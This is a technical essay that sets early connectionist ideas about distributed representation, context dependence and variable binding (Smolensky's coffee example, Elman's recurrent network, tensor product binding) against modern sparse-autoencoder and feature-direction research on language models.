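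The experiment would be most reliable in a network whose features the experimenter has chosen, because sparse autoencoders can create misleading overlaps. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that an autoencoder with too few active features learns directions that mix correlated features, even when the true features are orthogonal. Costa and Tolooshams found that the autoencoder's design also affects how much features overlap when they are active together.

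Hinton's family-tree network already covers much of this experiment. It learned overlapping patterns for people and was then tested on new questions about them. But it had only six units for 24 people, so the patterns had to overlap, and Hinton did not report a comparison with a wider network whose patterns were forced to be orthogonal.

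## Do representations come apart into stable pieces?

The comparisons of overlap so far have assumed that a feature such as "purrs" has the same direction whichever animal is purring. Without this assumption, a dictionary of directions could not list what a network represents, because an entry could mean different things in different contexts. Two connectionists, Smolensky and the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, argued that context does change the pattern that represents a thing, and this is where the older view differs most from the modern one.

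### Coffee without the cup

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, two defenders of symbolic theories, argued against connectionism on the grounds that thoughts must have parts. In a 1984 debate, Pylyshyn suggested that a connectionist might extract one such part, the pattern for coffee, by subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. Researchers later used the same kind of arithmetic on word vectors to get from "king" to "queen".

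Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) uses an imaginary set of units to subtract the representation of an empty cup from that of a cup with coffee. The cup with coffee turns on units for an upright container with a handle, a hot liquid, a burnt odour, a brown liquid with a flat top, a brown liquid with curved sides and bottom, and a brown liquid touching porcelain. The empty cup turns on only the container unit, so five units remain after the subtraction. They represent coffee, but only as it is in a cup. Starting with a can with coffee, a tree with coffee or a man with coffee would each leave a different pattern.

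Suppose that subtracting an empty can from a can of ground coffee leaves five features: a brown powder with a flat top, a brown powder with curved sides and bottom, a brown powder touching metal, a dry powder and a burnt odour. Only the odour is also on the cup's list, so the cosine similarity of the two coffee patterns is 1/5. But the similarity depends on how fine the features are. If "brown", "liquid", "powder" and "flat top" each have their own unit, the cup and the can are left with seven units each and share four of them, so the similarity rises to 4/7. Smolensky acknowledged that a real network should have finer features than those in his example.

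Smolensky concluded that the division into coffee and cup is only approximate, because a unit such as "brown liquid touching porcelain" belongs to both, and that the coffee part itself depends on context. In a network, context changes a symbol's internal make-up, whereas in a symbolic system it consists of the other symbols around it. He thought the various coffee patterns still have a family resemblance. Because the network responds to what they have in common, this resemblance fills much of the role that an identical symbol has in a conventional program.

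The pattern for coffee changes in the example, but the units keep their meanings. A burnt odour is the same feature in a cup and in a can. A modern researcher could accept the example as long as the dictionary contained an entry for the odour and none for coffee. But sparse autoencoders do find entries for everyday things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and researchers treat each as one direction wherever it occurs, which conflicts with the example. The example is imaginary, so it isn't evidence of how large the context-dependent part is in a trained network. That part was small for the elephant and the pink ball in Klindt and colleagues' image model.

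### A word that changes with its sentence

Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, studied context in a network he had trained to read sentences one word at a time and predict the next word. After each word, the network copied the activations of its 70 hidden units to a set of context units, which fed back into the hidden units along with the next word. The hidden state therefore depended on both the current word and the words before it.

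The vocabulary had 23 items, and each turned on a single input unit, so the input did not indicate which words were nouns or which were plural. A small grammar generated the sentences. Verbs agreed with their subjects, and some required an object while others could not take one. Relative clauses could nest inside each other, as in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear". To predict the form of the last verb in such a sentence, the network must retain information about the first noun while it processes the words in between.

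When Elman trained the network on the full range of sentences from the start, it failed to learn them. It succeeded when he began with 10,000 simple sentences and then moved to sets in which 25, 50 and finally 75 per cent of the sentences contained relative clauses. On new sentences, its predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with the actual probabilities of each next word. After "boys who Mary chases", the network predicted a verb. In a simple sentence "chases" needs an object immediately after it, but here "boys" is already its object.

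To see how the network did this, Elman used *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions form a rotated set of axes, each a weighted sum of all 70 units. Elman then traced the hidden state along a few of these axes as the network read a sentence.

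The states for "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" separated along the second axis at the first noun, stayed apart through the relative clause, and came together at the main verb, after which it no longer mattered whether the subject was singular or plural. Nouns occupied different positions on the first and third axes depending on whether they were subjects or objects, and verbs differed according to whether they took an object. A relative clause followed the same path as the main clause on the first and eleventh axes, but shifted to one side. Each further level of embedding shifted the path again, and the positions became unreliable after about three levels. The word "boy" therefore produced a different state depending on where it appeared in the sentence.

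Elman concluded that the network has no representation of a word in isolation. He compared words to the numbers in a lock's combination. Each number moves the lock to a new state, and its effect depends on the numbers before it. The numbers are no longer inside the lock once it is open, whereas we usually picture words as building blocks that stay the same in the sentences built from them.

His plots also fit the opposite reading. The fourth axis separated nouns from verbs whatever the noun's role in the sentence, and the second axis recorded the number of the main subject. These axes behave much like modern feature directions because they keep the same meaning in different sentences. If the state were the sum of one vector for the word, one for its role and one for its depth in the sentence, the whole state for "boy" would still change from place to place, and each deeper clause would repeat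 the same path with a shift. The plots do not match such a sum exactly, because the position of a relative clause also depended on which noun it described. Each plot covers at most two of the 70 dimensions, so they cannot show how much of the state for "boy" stays constant.

### Dictionaries that change with their size

A sparse autoencoder gives each entry in its dictionary a direction that stays the same for every input, but the entries themselves change with the size of the dictionary. In *feature splitting*, several narrower entries in a larger dictionary replace a broad entry in a small one. For example, in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a general San Francisco feature in a small dictionary and separate features for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio in the largest. Researchers hope that the entries are the network's own features, so that they can work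 out what each one means once and rely on that meaning everywhere. But if the entries depend on a dictionary size that the researchers chose, they may describe the autoencoder as much as the model.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that splitting is a passing stage. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on a text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single vector, and looked for features that respond to the first letters of the input. The table shows how often some of these features were active for each of four input beginnings.

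| Entries in the dictionary | Feature | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | broad "a" feature | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | broad "a" feature | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | "ab" feature | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 131,072 | broad "a" feature | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | "ab" feature | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

In the middle dictionary, the feature for "a" seems to have split, because it misses most inputs that begin with "ab", "ap" or "as". In the largest dictionary, the broad feature appears again alongside the narrower ones.

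Peng and colleagues explain this with a family of three features, "pet", "dog" and "cat", whose directions are orthogonal and have length 1. A text about a dog has the vector pet + dog, and a text about a cat has pet + cat. If the dictionary has only one entry for this family, the best choice is mostly "pet" with a little of each animal, and it is active for both texts. With two entries, the best choices are pet + dog and pet + cat, which reconstruct both texts exactly, but neither is active for pets in general. The dictionary needs three entries to contain "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. Peng and colleagues call the true features atoms and the mixtures molecules.

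Even a large dictionary can contain molecules instead of atoms, because each text needs two active atoms but only one active molecule. An autoencoder that allows too few active entries will keep the molecules. A penalty on total strength has the same effect, since it is √2 (about 1.41) for the molecule and 2 for the two atoms. When Peng and colleagues allowed their smaller autoencoders as many active entries as the largest ones, the "a" feature was no longer temporarily lost.

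Molecules also cause some of the misleading overlaps that autoencoders can create. The vectors pet + dog and pet + cat have a cosine similarity of ½, even though the atoms pet, dog and cat are orthogonal. Among the entries for words beginning with "a", the median similarity was 0.144 in a dictionary of about 32,000 entries and 0.008 in one of 131,072.

### The theory of atomic features and its tests

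The theory assumes that every activation vector is a sum of at most K atoms, each with its own strength, out of a much larger number M, and that different choices of atoms and strengths always give different vectors. Peng and colleagues prove that if the inputs include varied enough strengths for every combination of K atoms, no other dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer active entries per input. A dictionary with fewer entries in total would need at least 2K active entries for some inputs.

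In practice nobody knows M, and every dictionary is probably too small. The second theorem covers this case. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all the atoms outside the m most common. A good enough dictionary with m entries then approximately recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant. A larger dictionary leaves fewer atoms out, so T(m) falls and the dictionary recovers more of the common ones.

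This guarantee is weak. If the probability of the ith most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size. Going from 4,096 to 131,072 entries makes the dictionary 32 times larger but raises the guaranteed number less than sixfold. In simulations, autoencoders recovered a much larger share. The theorem also assumes that, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other, which fails for "dog" and "pet". For such families, a further theorem guarantees entries that are active at the right times but does not fix their directions, so an entry for "dog minus some pet" would work as well as one for "dog".

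Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on embedding models from Google and Nvidia, using 90 million texts. They counted two entries as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

The first prediction is that many entries in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. In the dictionaries with 4,096 entries, 73 per cent of entries for one model and 69 per cent for the other had a match in all five larger dictionaries. The second is that dictionaries trained on different texts should share entries. Between 26 and 59 per cent matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components, which depend heavily on the data. The third is that large dictionaries should contain both broad and narrow features. For letters, places and biological species, the two largest sizes gave the best results at every level. The largest dictionary for Google's model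 included chains of features from broad to narrow, such as music, jazz and John Coltrane.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that larger dictionaries only ever divide features more finely, but weaker evidence for atoms. Nearly a third of the entries in the dictionaries of 4,096 did not persist, and a defender of the theory can call any of them a molecule that a still larger dictionary would split. Such failures cannot refute the theory without an independent way to tell when a dictionary is large enough. Only about 11,000 of the 131,072 entries matched between the two models by how similarly they were active on the same texts, although that is a harder test. None of the three tests involved changing a feature to see whether a model uses it. Peng and colleagues name the internal activations of language models as a natural next step, and Elman's argument is about states of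 this kind, which change with every word.

### Days on a circle

Some things a network represents have no obvious smallest pieces, because they vary continuously or repeat in a cycle. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points in order around a circle, and do the same for the months. They then changed the position on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. This pushed the models towards the answer that matched the new position, so the circle was part of the calculation.

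On such a circle, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, and moving forward a day means rotating by that angle. The step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector represents "one day later". Engels and colleagues called a feature irreducible if it cannot be split into simpler features that either vary independently or never occur together. They argued that the circle is irreducible, which would refute the claim that every feature is a single direction.

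Prieto and colleagues replied that two processes can produce such shapes from one-dimensional features. The first is the overlap that correlated words develop when a network has too few dimensions. In Wikipedia text, "January" occurs more often with "February" and "December" than with "August", and principal component analysis of the raw word counts alone arranges the months in a circle. A small network that compressed 10,000 words into 1,000 dimensions arranged the months' directions in the same way. But a linear readout still recovered each month separately, with 98 per cent of its variance, so each month is an ordinary feature and the circle describes how the twelve directions overlap. As the researchers added dimensions, the months became orthogonal and their circle disappeared, while the Roman numerals stayed in order.

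This cannot explain circles that appear when the data contain no correlations. A network trained on clock arithmetic forms a circle even if each pair of numbers occurs only once. Prieto and colleagues say that such a network represents the sine and cosine of an angle, each of which can be read out with a weighted sum. They found the same in a network that judged the relative positions of American cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. Readouts fitted to the coordinates of some cities predicted the coordinates of the others almost perfectly.

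They then tested whether the networks use these quantities. When they kept only the directions for the coordinates and replaced the other 90 per cent or more of the dimensions with averages, accuracy on the map task fell from 98 to 93 per cent. For clock arithmetic, keeping only the sines and cosines reduced accuracy from 100 to 94 per cent. When they removed only these directions, accuracy fell to 22 per cent on the map task and 3 per cent on clock arithmetic.

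The first process explains circles of words that occur together well, at least in small networks. In the second, the sine and the cosine do not vary independently, since each leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the circle remains irreducible in Engels and colleagues' sense. Any other pair of perpendicular axes in the same plane would describe the circle equally well, so it seems more natural to treat the plane as the feature, even though a linear readout can extract either coordinate.

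### Curves and broad detectors

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) examined a continuous quantity in an existing language model, the smallest version of Llama 3.2. The prompts were long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had roughly the same mean and spread as the list. The activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along a curve. Changing the spread instead of the mean produced a second curve.

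Simple readouts could still tell nine different means apart, with an accuracy of 87 per cent in the first layer and 99 per cent in the last. But a readout trained to separate one pair of means, such as 300 and 350, did well on nearby pairs and worse on distant ones. Neighbouring readouts were similar, and the researchers could estimate the one for a mean of 350 from those for 300 and 400. Each readout therefore covered a part of the curve that overlapped with its neighbours' parts, and no single direction worked along the whole curve.

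The curvature also mattered for steering the model. The usual method adds a multiple of the difference between two average activations, here those for means of 300 and 700. Halfway along this straight line, the mean of the model's predictions reached 500 as intended, but their spread, which should have stayed the same, was far too large. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to its original value.

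In coarse coding, fixed directions can produce this behaviour. Suppose five detectors respond most strongly to the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each detector's response falls steadily to zero at a distance of 2 from that value. The table gives the responses to three values, together with the point halfway between the patterns for 1 and 3.

| | Detector 0 | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 | Detector 4 |
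|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Value 2 | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Value 3 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Halfway between 1 and 3 | ¼ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ¼ |

The halfway pattern is centred on 2, but it is flatter and wider than the pattern the value 2 produces. This resembles the excessive spread in Sarfati and colleagues' experiment, although nobody has shown that Llama contains such detectors. As the value changes, the activity of the five detectors traces a curve, even though each detector has a fixed direction orthogonal to the others. Peng and colleagues make a similar argument for atoms. They show that features with unrelated directions can form a curved shape if their strengths are correlated, and that small sets of their features reproduce the shapes for dates and colours.

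In Hinton and colleagues' code for the position of a dot, the broad detectors keep their meanings, but the positions they jointly locate are not among the pieces. A dictionary could describe a curve in Llama in the same way, with broad entries that each cover a stretch of it. However, a smooth curve has no set number of stretches, so a larger dictionary could divide it ever more finely without reaching a last level, unlike the splitting of "pet" into "dog" and "cat".

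### What the lists of evidence can establish

Lee and colleagues collected studies that support or contradict the claim that features are directions. The table gives a selection.

| Feature | Model | Reported arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, plural, translation | Llama 2 7B | direction |
| Liberal or conservative viewpoint | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B | direction |
| Release dates of books | Llama 2, Pythia | direction |
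| Relation of part to whole | Llama 2 7B | no direction found |
| Days and months | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B | circle |
| Numbers in two-digit addition | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B | spiral |
| Chemical elements | Llama 3 70B | spiral |
| Position in a sequence | a recurrent network | concentric layers |

Finding that some features are directions cannot establish the strong hypothesis that all features are. Lee and colleagues also note that linear structure is usually clearest in the middle layers, and that non-linear cases come most often from the last layer, the only layer for which a theory explains why features should be linear.

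Lee and colleagues treat the circles as counterexamples to the strong hypothesis, whereas Prieto and colleagues and Peng and colleagues describe the same activations using other features. The disagreement is hard to settle because, under Lee and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on exactly what quantity a linear readout must predict and how much error is allowed.

A network might represent the days of the week as seven points spaced evenly around a circle. A linear readout can then identify the day, since each day's direction gives its highest reading for that day. But it can't recover the day's number, from 1 to 7, because every weighted sum rises around half the circle and falls around the other half, so none can increase steadily through the week. The same activations therefore support the hypothesis that features are directions if the feature is the day's identity, and contradict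 it if the feature is the day's number. To decide between these descriptions, we would have to know which features the network uses, and no one has a list of them.

### Results that would count against each side

Repeating Peng and colleagues' tests inside a language model could produce the strongest evidence against the modern hope of a single dictionary. Larger dictionaries would not be approaching a fixed list if, with enough active entries allowed, the share of persistent entries stopped growing, the broad features never returned, and autoencoders trained from different starting points still produced different dictionaries. It would also count against this hope if a direction for coffee that researchers found in texts about cups had no effect, or a different one, in texts about cans and coffee trees.

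The corresponding test for Smolensky and Elman is to repeat the subtraction in a trained network with many objects and contexts. Researchers could record the state for each word in every role and at every depth, and fit it as the sum of one vector for the word, one for the role and one for the depth. A small remainder would mean that words are building blocks after all. It would mean the same if adding a single coffee vector to a context it did not come from made the model behave as if coffee were there.

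A large remainder would support Smolensky and Elman only if removing it changed the network's predictions. Elman's network gave successive relative clauses different states even where its task did not require it to tell them apart, so a state can vary with context without affecting what the network does.

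## Recording what goes with what

Even if every feature keeps the same direction in every context, a list of the features present does not show which of them belong together. Connectionists ran into this problem early, and it became the centre of their dispute with symbolic theorists. Researchers now face it again in language models.

### A red triangle and a blue square

O'Reilly and Busby describe a network with separate units for colours and shapes in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*. A picture of a red triangle and a blue square turns on the units for red, blue, triangle and square. A picture of a blue triangle and a red square turns on the same four units, so the rest of the network cannot distinguish the two pictures. This is called the *binding problem*. Rosenblatt's example of a triangle and a square shows the same confusion, and Hinton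 and colleagues described it in 1986 for two dots.

A table of the first picture shows what is missing.

| | Triangle | Square | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The colour units record the row totals and the shape units record the column totals, but no unit records a cell. If we swap the ones and zeros, we get the second picture, which has the same totals. Feature directions have the same problem, because red + triangle + blue + square is the same vector however we pair the terms.

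A conventional program avoids the problem by keeping a record for each object, with its colour and shape in neighbouring memory locations. Some neuroscientists have proposed that the brain uses timing instead. The units for red and triangle would fire together at one moment, and those for blue and square at another. But this needs activity that changes over time, so it cannot work within a single activation vector.

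### Units for combinations

The first answer in the 1986 chapter is *conjunctive coding*, which uses units for combinations of features, like the cells of the table. Hinton and colleagues showed why a network may need such units even when only one item is present. In the vocabulary with "wig" and "leg", every string consists of w or l, then i or e, then g or r, but only those two of the eight possible strings are words.

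Suppose a decision unit receives one weight from each letter and must turn on only for words. Writing each letter for its weight, we have

(w + i + g) + (l + e + g) = (w + e + g) + (l + i + g)

The left side is the total input for the two words, and the right side is the total for the non-words "weg" and "lig". The totals are equal, so the two words cannot both be above the threshold while both non-words are below it. If the units for the pairs "wi" and "le" and the unit for g each have a weight of 1, and the threshold is 1½, the decision unit turns on only when a string contains one of the pairs and ends in g.

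The network does not need a unit for each whole word, so the code can stay distributed. But some tasks depend on combinations of three or more features, and it is hard to know in advance which combinations matter, so Hinton and colleagues preferred to let a learning procedure find them.

The obvious drawback is the number of units. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 units if they are separate and 100 if every combination has its own. With ten sizes as well, the numbers are 30 and 1,000. O'Reilly and Busby argue that this growth comes from the localist assumption that each combination needs a separate unit. In their example with three colours and three shapes, there are nine pairs of pictures that the six ordinary feature units can't distinguish. Adding one unit that responds to a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle distinguishes the pictures in all nine pairs. For instance, the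 unit is off for a red triangle with a blue square and on for a red square with a blue triangle.

They also trained a network with 200 hidden units to answer questions about two objects on a grid, such as where one was in relation to the other. Many hidden units came to respond to combinations of object, location and relation. For familiar objects in new locations, the network was right about 95 per cent of the time after training on about a quarter of the 62,400 possible inputs, and about 80 per cent of the time after training on about a tenth. For two objects it had never seen, the error rate levelled off at about 15 per cent.

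Critics had doubted that conjunctive units could generalize at all, but this result shows that they can in a small world. However, the new objects were new combinations of the same eight features, and another learning algorithm made about twice as many errors.

### An identity in a role

Objects have parts as well as properties, and the parts have to be in the right places. The PDP group couldn't represent a whole by adding the patterns of its parts, because it already used shared subpatterns to represent types. The pattern for a chimpanzee, for example, contained the subpattern for an ape. If the pattern for a face contained the pattern for a nose in the same way, the network would treat a face as a kind of nose.

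One remedy is to reserve a group of units for each role, such as an "agent" group for the chimpanzees and a "patient" group for the onions they like. The items are still distributed, because either group can hold any pattern, but the roles are local. The network can hold only one such fact at a time unless it has several copies of these groups.

Hinton and colleagues preferred a method that Hinton had proposed in 1981. The network combines an identity with a role to produce a new pattern, such as one for "chimpanzee as agent", and represents the whole as the sum of these combined patterns. The new pattern does not contain the chimpanzee pattern as a part. The network must therefore be able to build the combined pattern from an identity and a role, and to recover the identity when given the role.

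This would serve the same purpose as a pointer in a conventional computer, which lets one structure refer to another by its address. People can think of a company as one item in a story, then turn their attention to its staff, each of whom has a history. Hinton and colleagues saw the essence of symbol processing as the ability to package a whole structure into a reduced form, use that form inside a larger structure and expand it again later. But they only sketched the mechanism and gave no formula for the combined patterns.

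### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a set of active features has no *constituent structure*, meaning it is not built from parts as a sentence is built from words. They compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". A symbolic machine writes "A&B" on a tape, which literally contains "A", so it can use one rule, writing down P, for every expression of the form "P&Q". In the connectionist machine, a node labelled "A&B" sends activation to a node labelled "A". Only the label has parts, and changing the labels would not change how the machine works.

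They argue that spreading each node over many units would not help, because a pattern can have many units without having parts that are themselves representations. Microfeatures are representations, but they are the wrong kind of part, because "has a handle" is part of the meaning of "cup", whereas "Mary" is part of the sentence "John loves Mary" itself.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main evidence was that thought is *systematic*. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A person who learned English from a phrase book could know one of these sentences without the other, but a native speaker who knows one also knows the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to bet that an animal able to learn to choose pictures in which a square is larger than a triangle could also learn to choose pictures in which the triangle is larger. We should expect this if the two thoughts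 consist of the same parts in different arrangements, whereas it would be a coincidence if each thought had its own node.

They also considered features that include a role, such as {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}. These distinguish the two thoughts about John and Mary, but the binding problem returns when there are two facts. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has the same six features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features, such as "John as the lover of Mary", would separate them, but a network that represented 1,000 people would need about a million such features for love alone.

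Fodor and Pylyshyn raised a further objection to Hinton's combinations of identity and role. If "John-agent" and "John-patient" are primitive features, they are no more related to each other than either is to "has a handle", so nothing explains why a mind that has one also has the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbolic machine, but argued that connectionism would then be a theory of the mind's hardware, not its psychology. The PDP group also meant its patterns to implement symbolic schemes, so the two sides were closer than the argument suggests. The objection to role features is decisive if their patterns are arbitrary, but much weaker if one operation produces all of them from a shared set of identities and roles. The 1986 chapter required such an operation but did not supply one.

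### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, supplied such an operation, in work that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a *filler*. In the string "aba", for example, the letters fill the roles of first, second and third position. Fillers and roles are both vectors. To bind a filler f to a role r, the network computes their *tensor product*, f ⊗ r, which lists every product of an entry of f and an entry of r. The whole structure is the sum

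s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Suppose the fillers are John = (1, 2) and Mary = (3, 1), and the roles are lover = (2, 1) and loved = (1, 1). Then

John ⊗ lover = (1 × 2, 1 × 1, 2 × 2, 2 × 1) = (2, 1, 4, 2)

Mary ⊗ loved = (3 × 1, 3 × 1, 1 × 1, 1 × 1) = (3, 3, 1, 1)

The vector for "John loves Mary" is their sum, (5, 4, 5, 3). For "Mary loves John", the same steps give (6, 3, 2, 1) + (1, 1, 2, 2) = (7, 4, 4, 3). Adding the vectors for John and Mary without roles gives (4, 3) for both sentences.

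To find out who the lover is, the network needs an *unbinding vector* whose inner product is 1 with the lover role and 0 with the loved role. Here it is (1, −1). The network applies it to each half of (5, 4, 5, 3):

5 − 4 = 1 and 5 − 3 = 2

The result is (1, 2), the vector for John. The unbinding vector for the loved role is (−1, 2), which gives (−5 + 8, −5 + 6) = (3, 1), the vector for Mary.

Smolensky proved that fillers can be recovered exactly if each role has only one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent. There can therefore be no more roles in use than entries in a role vector. The fillers can be any vectors.

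A network without the unbinding vectors can use the role vectors themselves, but it then gets interference unless the roles are orthogonal. Using (2, 1) for the lover gives (14, 13), which is 5 × John + 3 × Mary. The intrusion of Mary relative to John is 3/5. In general, when we look up role i, the relative intrusion from role j is

(rᵢ · rⱼ) / |rᵢ|²

Both answers from 1986 are special cases of the tensor product. If red, blue, triangle and square each have one unit, the tensor product has one unit for each combination of colour and shape, which is conjunctive coding. If only the roles are local, it has a separate group of units for each role. The memory for letter triples is also a tensor product, of three patterns, but Touretzky and Hinton discarded most of its units.

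The method does not automatically solve the problem of two facts. If we add the vectors for "John loves Mary" and "Bill hates Sally", using the same two roles for both verbs, the agent is John + Bill and the patient is Mary + Sally, so we again cannot tell who loves or hates whom. Smolensky describes this confusion with pairs of letters, where adding "ab" and "cd" gives the same result as adding "ad" and "cb" if the roles are first and second position. The two sums differ if the role of a is instead "comes before b".

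By the same reasoning, John's role should be "lover of Mary". This role can be a tensor product, lover ⊗ Mary, so the network does not need a new primitive feature for it. Vectors for a thousand people and one vector for "lover" are enough to build the million combinations that Fodor and Pylyshyn feared. But each further factor multiplies the number of units needed. With 100 units for each vector, a product of two needs 10,000 units and a product of three needs a million.

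Tensor products also determine how learning spreads. The inner product of two bound vectors is the product of the separate inner products:

(f ⊗ r) · (f′ ⊗ r′) = (f · f′)(r · r′)

If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas have a cosine similarity of ⅔, they keep that similarity when both are agents, so what the network learns about chimpanzees that eat onions still carries over to gorillas. But if the roles are orthogonal, "chimpanzee as agent" has no overlap with "chimpanzee as patient", so a fact the network learns about chimpanzees in one role will not carry over to the other unless the network first recovers the filler.

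### Whether the parts are present

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990) that the constituents of a tensor product are not really there. Whenever a symbolic machine writes "John loves Mary", it also writes "John". But in the worked example, the four units have activations of 5, 4, 5 and 3, and none of them has either of the values in John's pattern, (1, 2). They concluded that the constituents can't explain how the network behaves, because something that isn't present can't cause anything.

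They also argued that an explanation of systematicity must show why minds have to be systematic. Showing that a network can be systematic is not enough, because the same kind of network could also be unsystematic.

The argument about causes seems too strict. Recovering John takes only a weighted sum, so the next layer can respond to him in one step, as it can to any other feature that lies along a direction. Whether he has any effect depends on the network's weights, and an experimenter can test for an effect by changing the filler and observing the output.

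The argument about systematicity is harder to answer. The formula doesn't require a network to use the same vector for John in both roles, or to learn to unbind both roles. But a programmer can also write a symbolic grammar in which "Mary" occurs only as an object. Both theories therefore need a further explanation of why real minds can put any person in either role.

### Keeping the vector the same size

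A tensor product is larger than the vectors it binds, so it cannot serve as a filler in the same group of units. In the 1990s, Tony Plate, who had been a student of Hinton's, avoided this with *holographic reduced representations*. He bound vectors by *circular convolution*, which adds the entries of the tensor product together in groups. For vectors with three entries, the nine products become three sums:

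z₁ = f₁r₁ + f₂r₃ + f₃r₂

z₂ = f₁r₂ + f₂r₁ + f₃r₃

z₃ = f₁r₃ + f₂r₂ + f₃r₁

Plate's method produces a vector of the same size as the originals, so the vector for "John loves Mary" can fill a role in "Bill knows that John loves Mary". The 1986 chapter had described the need for this kind of packaging. With vectors of 1,000 entries, Plate's method needs 1,000 units, whereas a tensor product needs a million.

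A drawback of Plate's scheme is that it recovers fillers only approximately. If the vectors are long and random, convolving the bound vector with a reordered copy of the role vector gives the filler plus noise. The network then compares the result with its stored fillers and selects the closest. The method depends on nearly orthogonal directions in a large space, and the noise grows as the network adds more bound pairs. The possible pairs can greatly outnumber the dimensions, so the scheme is also a case of superposition in the modern sense.

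### What a dictionary of features could miss

Elhage and colleagues state that their 2022 paper on superposition does not engage with the binding problem. A weighted sum of feature directions describes only an unordered set of features. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) illustrates the limitation with a duck perched on a capybara. If the network adds only the vectors for the two animals, a capybara perched on a duck has the same representation.

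They asked what would happen if a network did record such relations and a researcher then applied dictionary learning, for example with a sparse autoencoder. In one mechanism they consider, the network represents the ordered pair (x, y) as

x + Ay

where A is a table of weights that turns y to a different direction. This is similar to what happens in an attention layer, the part of a transformer that copies information from one word to another. Every feature v now has a second direction, Av, for when it occurs in y. With 1,000 features, the dictionary lists 2,000 entries, and nothing in it indicates that v and Av stand for the same thing. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates *echo features*.

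Echo features could mislead researchers who try to steer a model. Suppose an attention layer adds a rotated copy of the previous word's vector to each word's vector. A researcher trains a probe for toxic text on the last word of each prompt, usually a harmless one such as "the". The probe finds an echo feature, the direction for "the previous word was toxic". This direction predicts toxic text well, but removing it leaves the direction for "the current word is toxic" in place. Several studies have found that the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour differs from the best one for changing it, although echo features are only one possible reason.

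If the network instead binds by multiplication, 1,000 features can produce a million combined directions. Some of these would be too rare to find. If two features each occur in one text in a thousand and are independent, they occur together in only one in a million. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that a dictionary might contain entries for "inspiring" and for "architecture" but miss "inspiring architecture". They use the term *dark matter* for features that standard methods systematically miss.

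These products differ from the molecules that Peng and colleagues found in small dictionaries. A molecule such as pet + dog is a sum, so a larger dictionary can split it into its atoms. The product red ⊗ triangle is not the sum of a direction for red and a direction for triangle. If triangle and square are orthogonal, red ⊗ triangle and red ⊗ square are orthogonal too, so the two red objects have no direction in common. A larger dictionary would find more of the combinations but would not show that "red" is part of both objects.

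Wattenberg and Viégas stress that these arguments are conjectural and rest on idealized cases. They point to features in a small language model that look like combinations, such as one for prepositions in scientific writing and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. But such features could also result from ordinary feature splitting. The direct evidence for tensor products is mixed. A study of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, had largely negative results, while another study found related structures in recurrent networks like the one Elman used.

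### Tags that link words

Unlike the networks of 1986, a transformer keeps a separate activation vector for every word in its context. In "a green square and a blue circle", each colour and each shape has its own vector. The model still has to record which words go together, but it does not have to put everything in one vector.

Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that large models from the Pythia and LLaMA families do this by adding *binding vectors*, which act as tags. In simplified form, the words have the vectors

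green + tag 1, square + tag 1, blue + tag 2, circle + tag 2

The models find the colour of the square by matching its tag to a colour's tag. The researchers tested this by changing the activations to swap the tags of two items. The models' answers changed as if the items had swapped partners. This intervention shows that the models use the tags.

Tags are a problem for dictionary learning because they may have no meaning of their own. The same tag could mark a square in one text and a person called Alice in another. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the tags could be effectively random, as long as different ones are far apart, in which case dictionary learning might find no structure in them.

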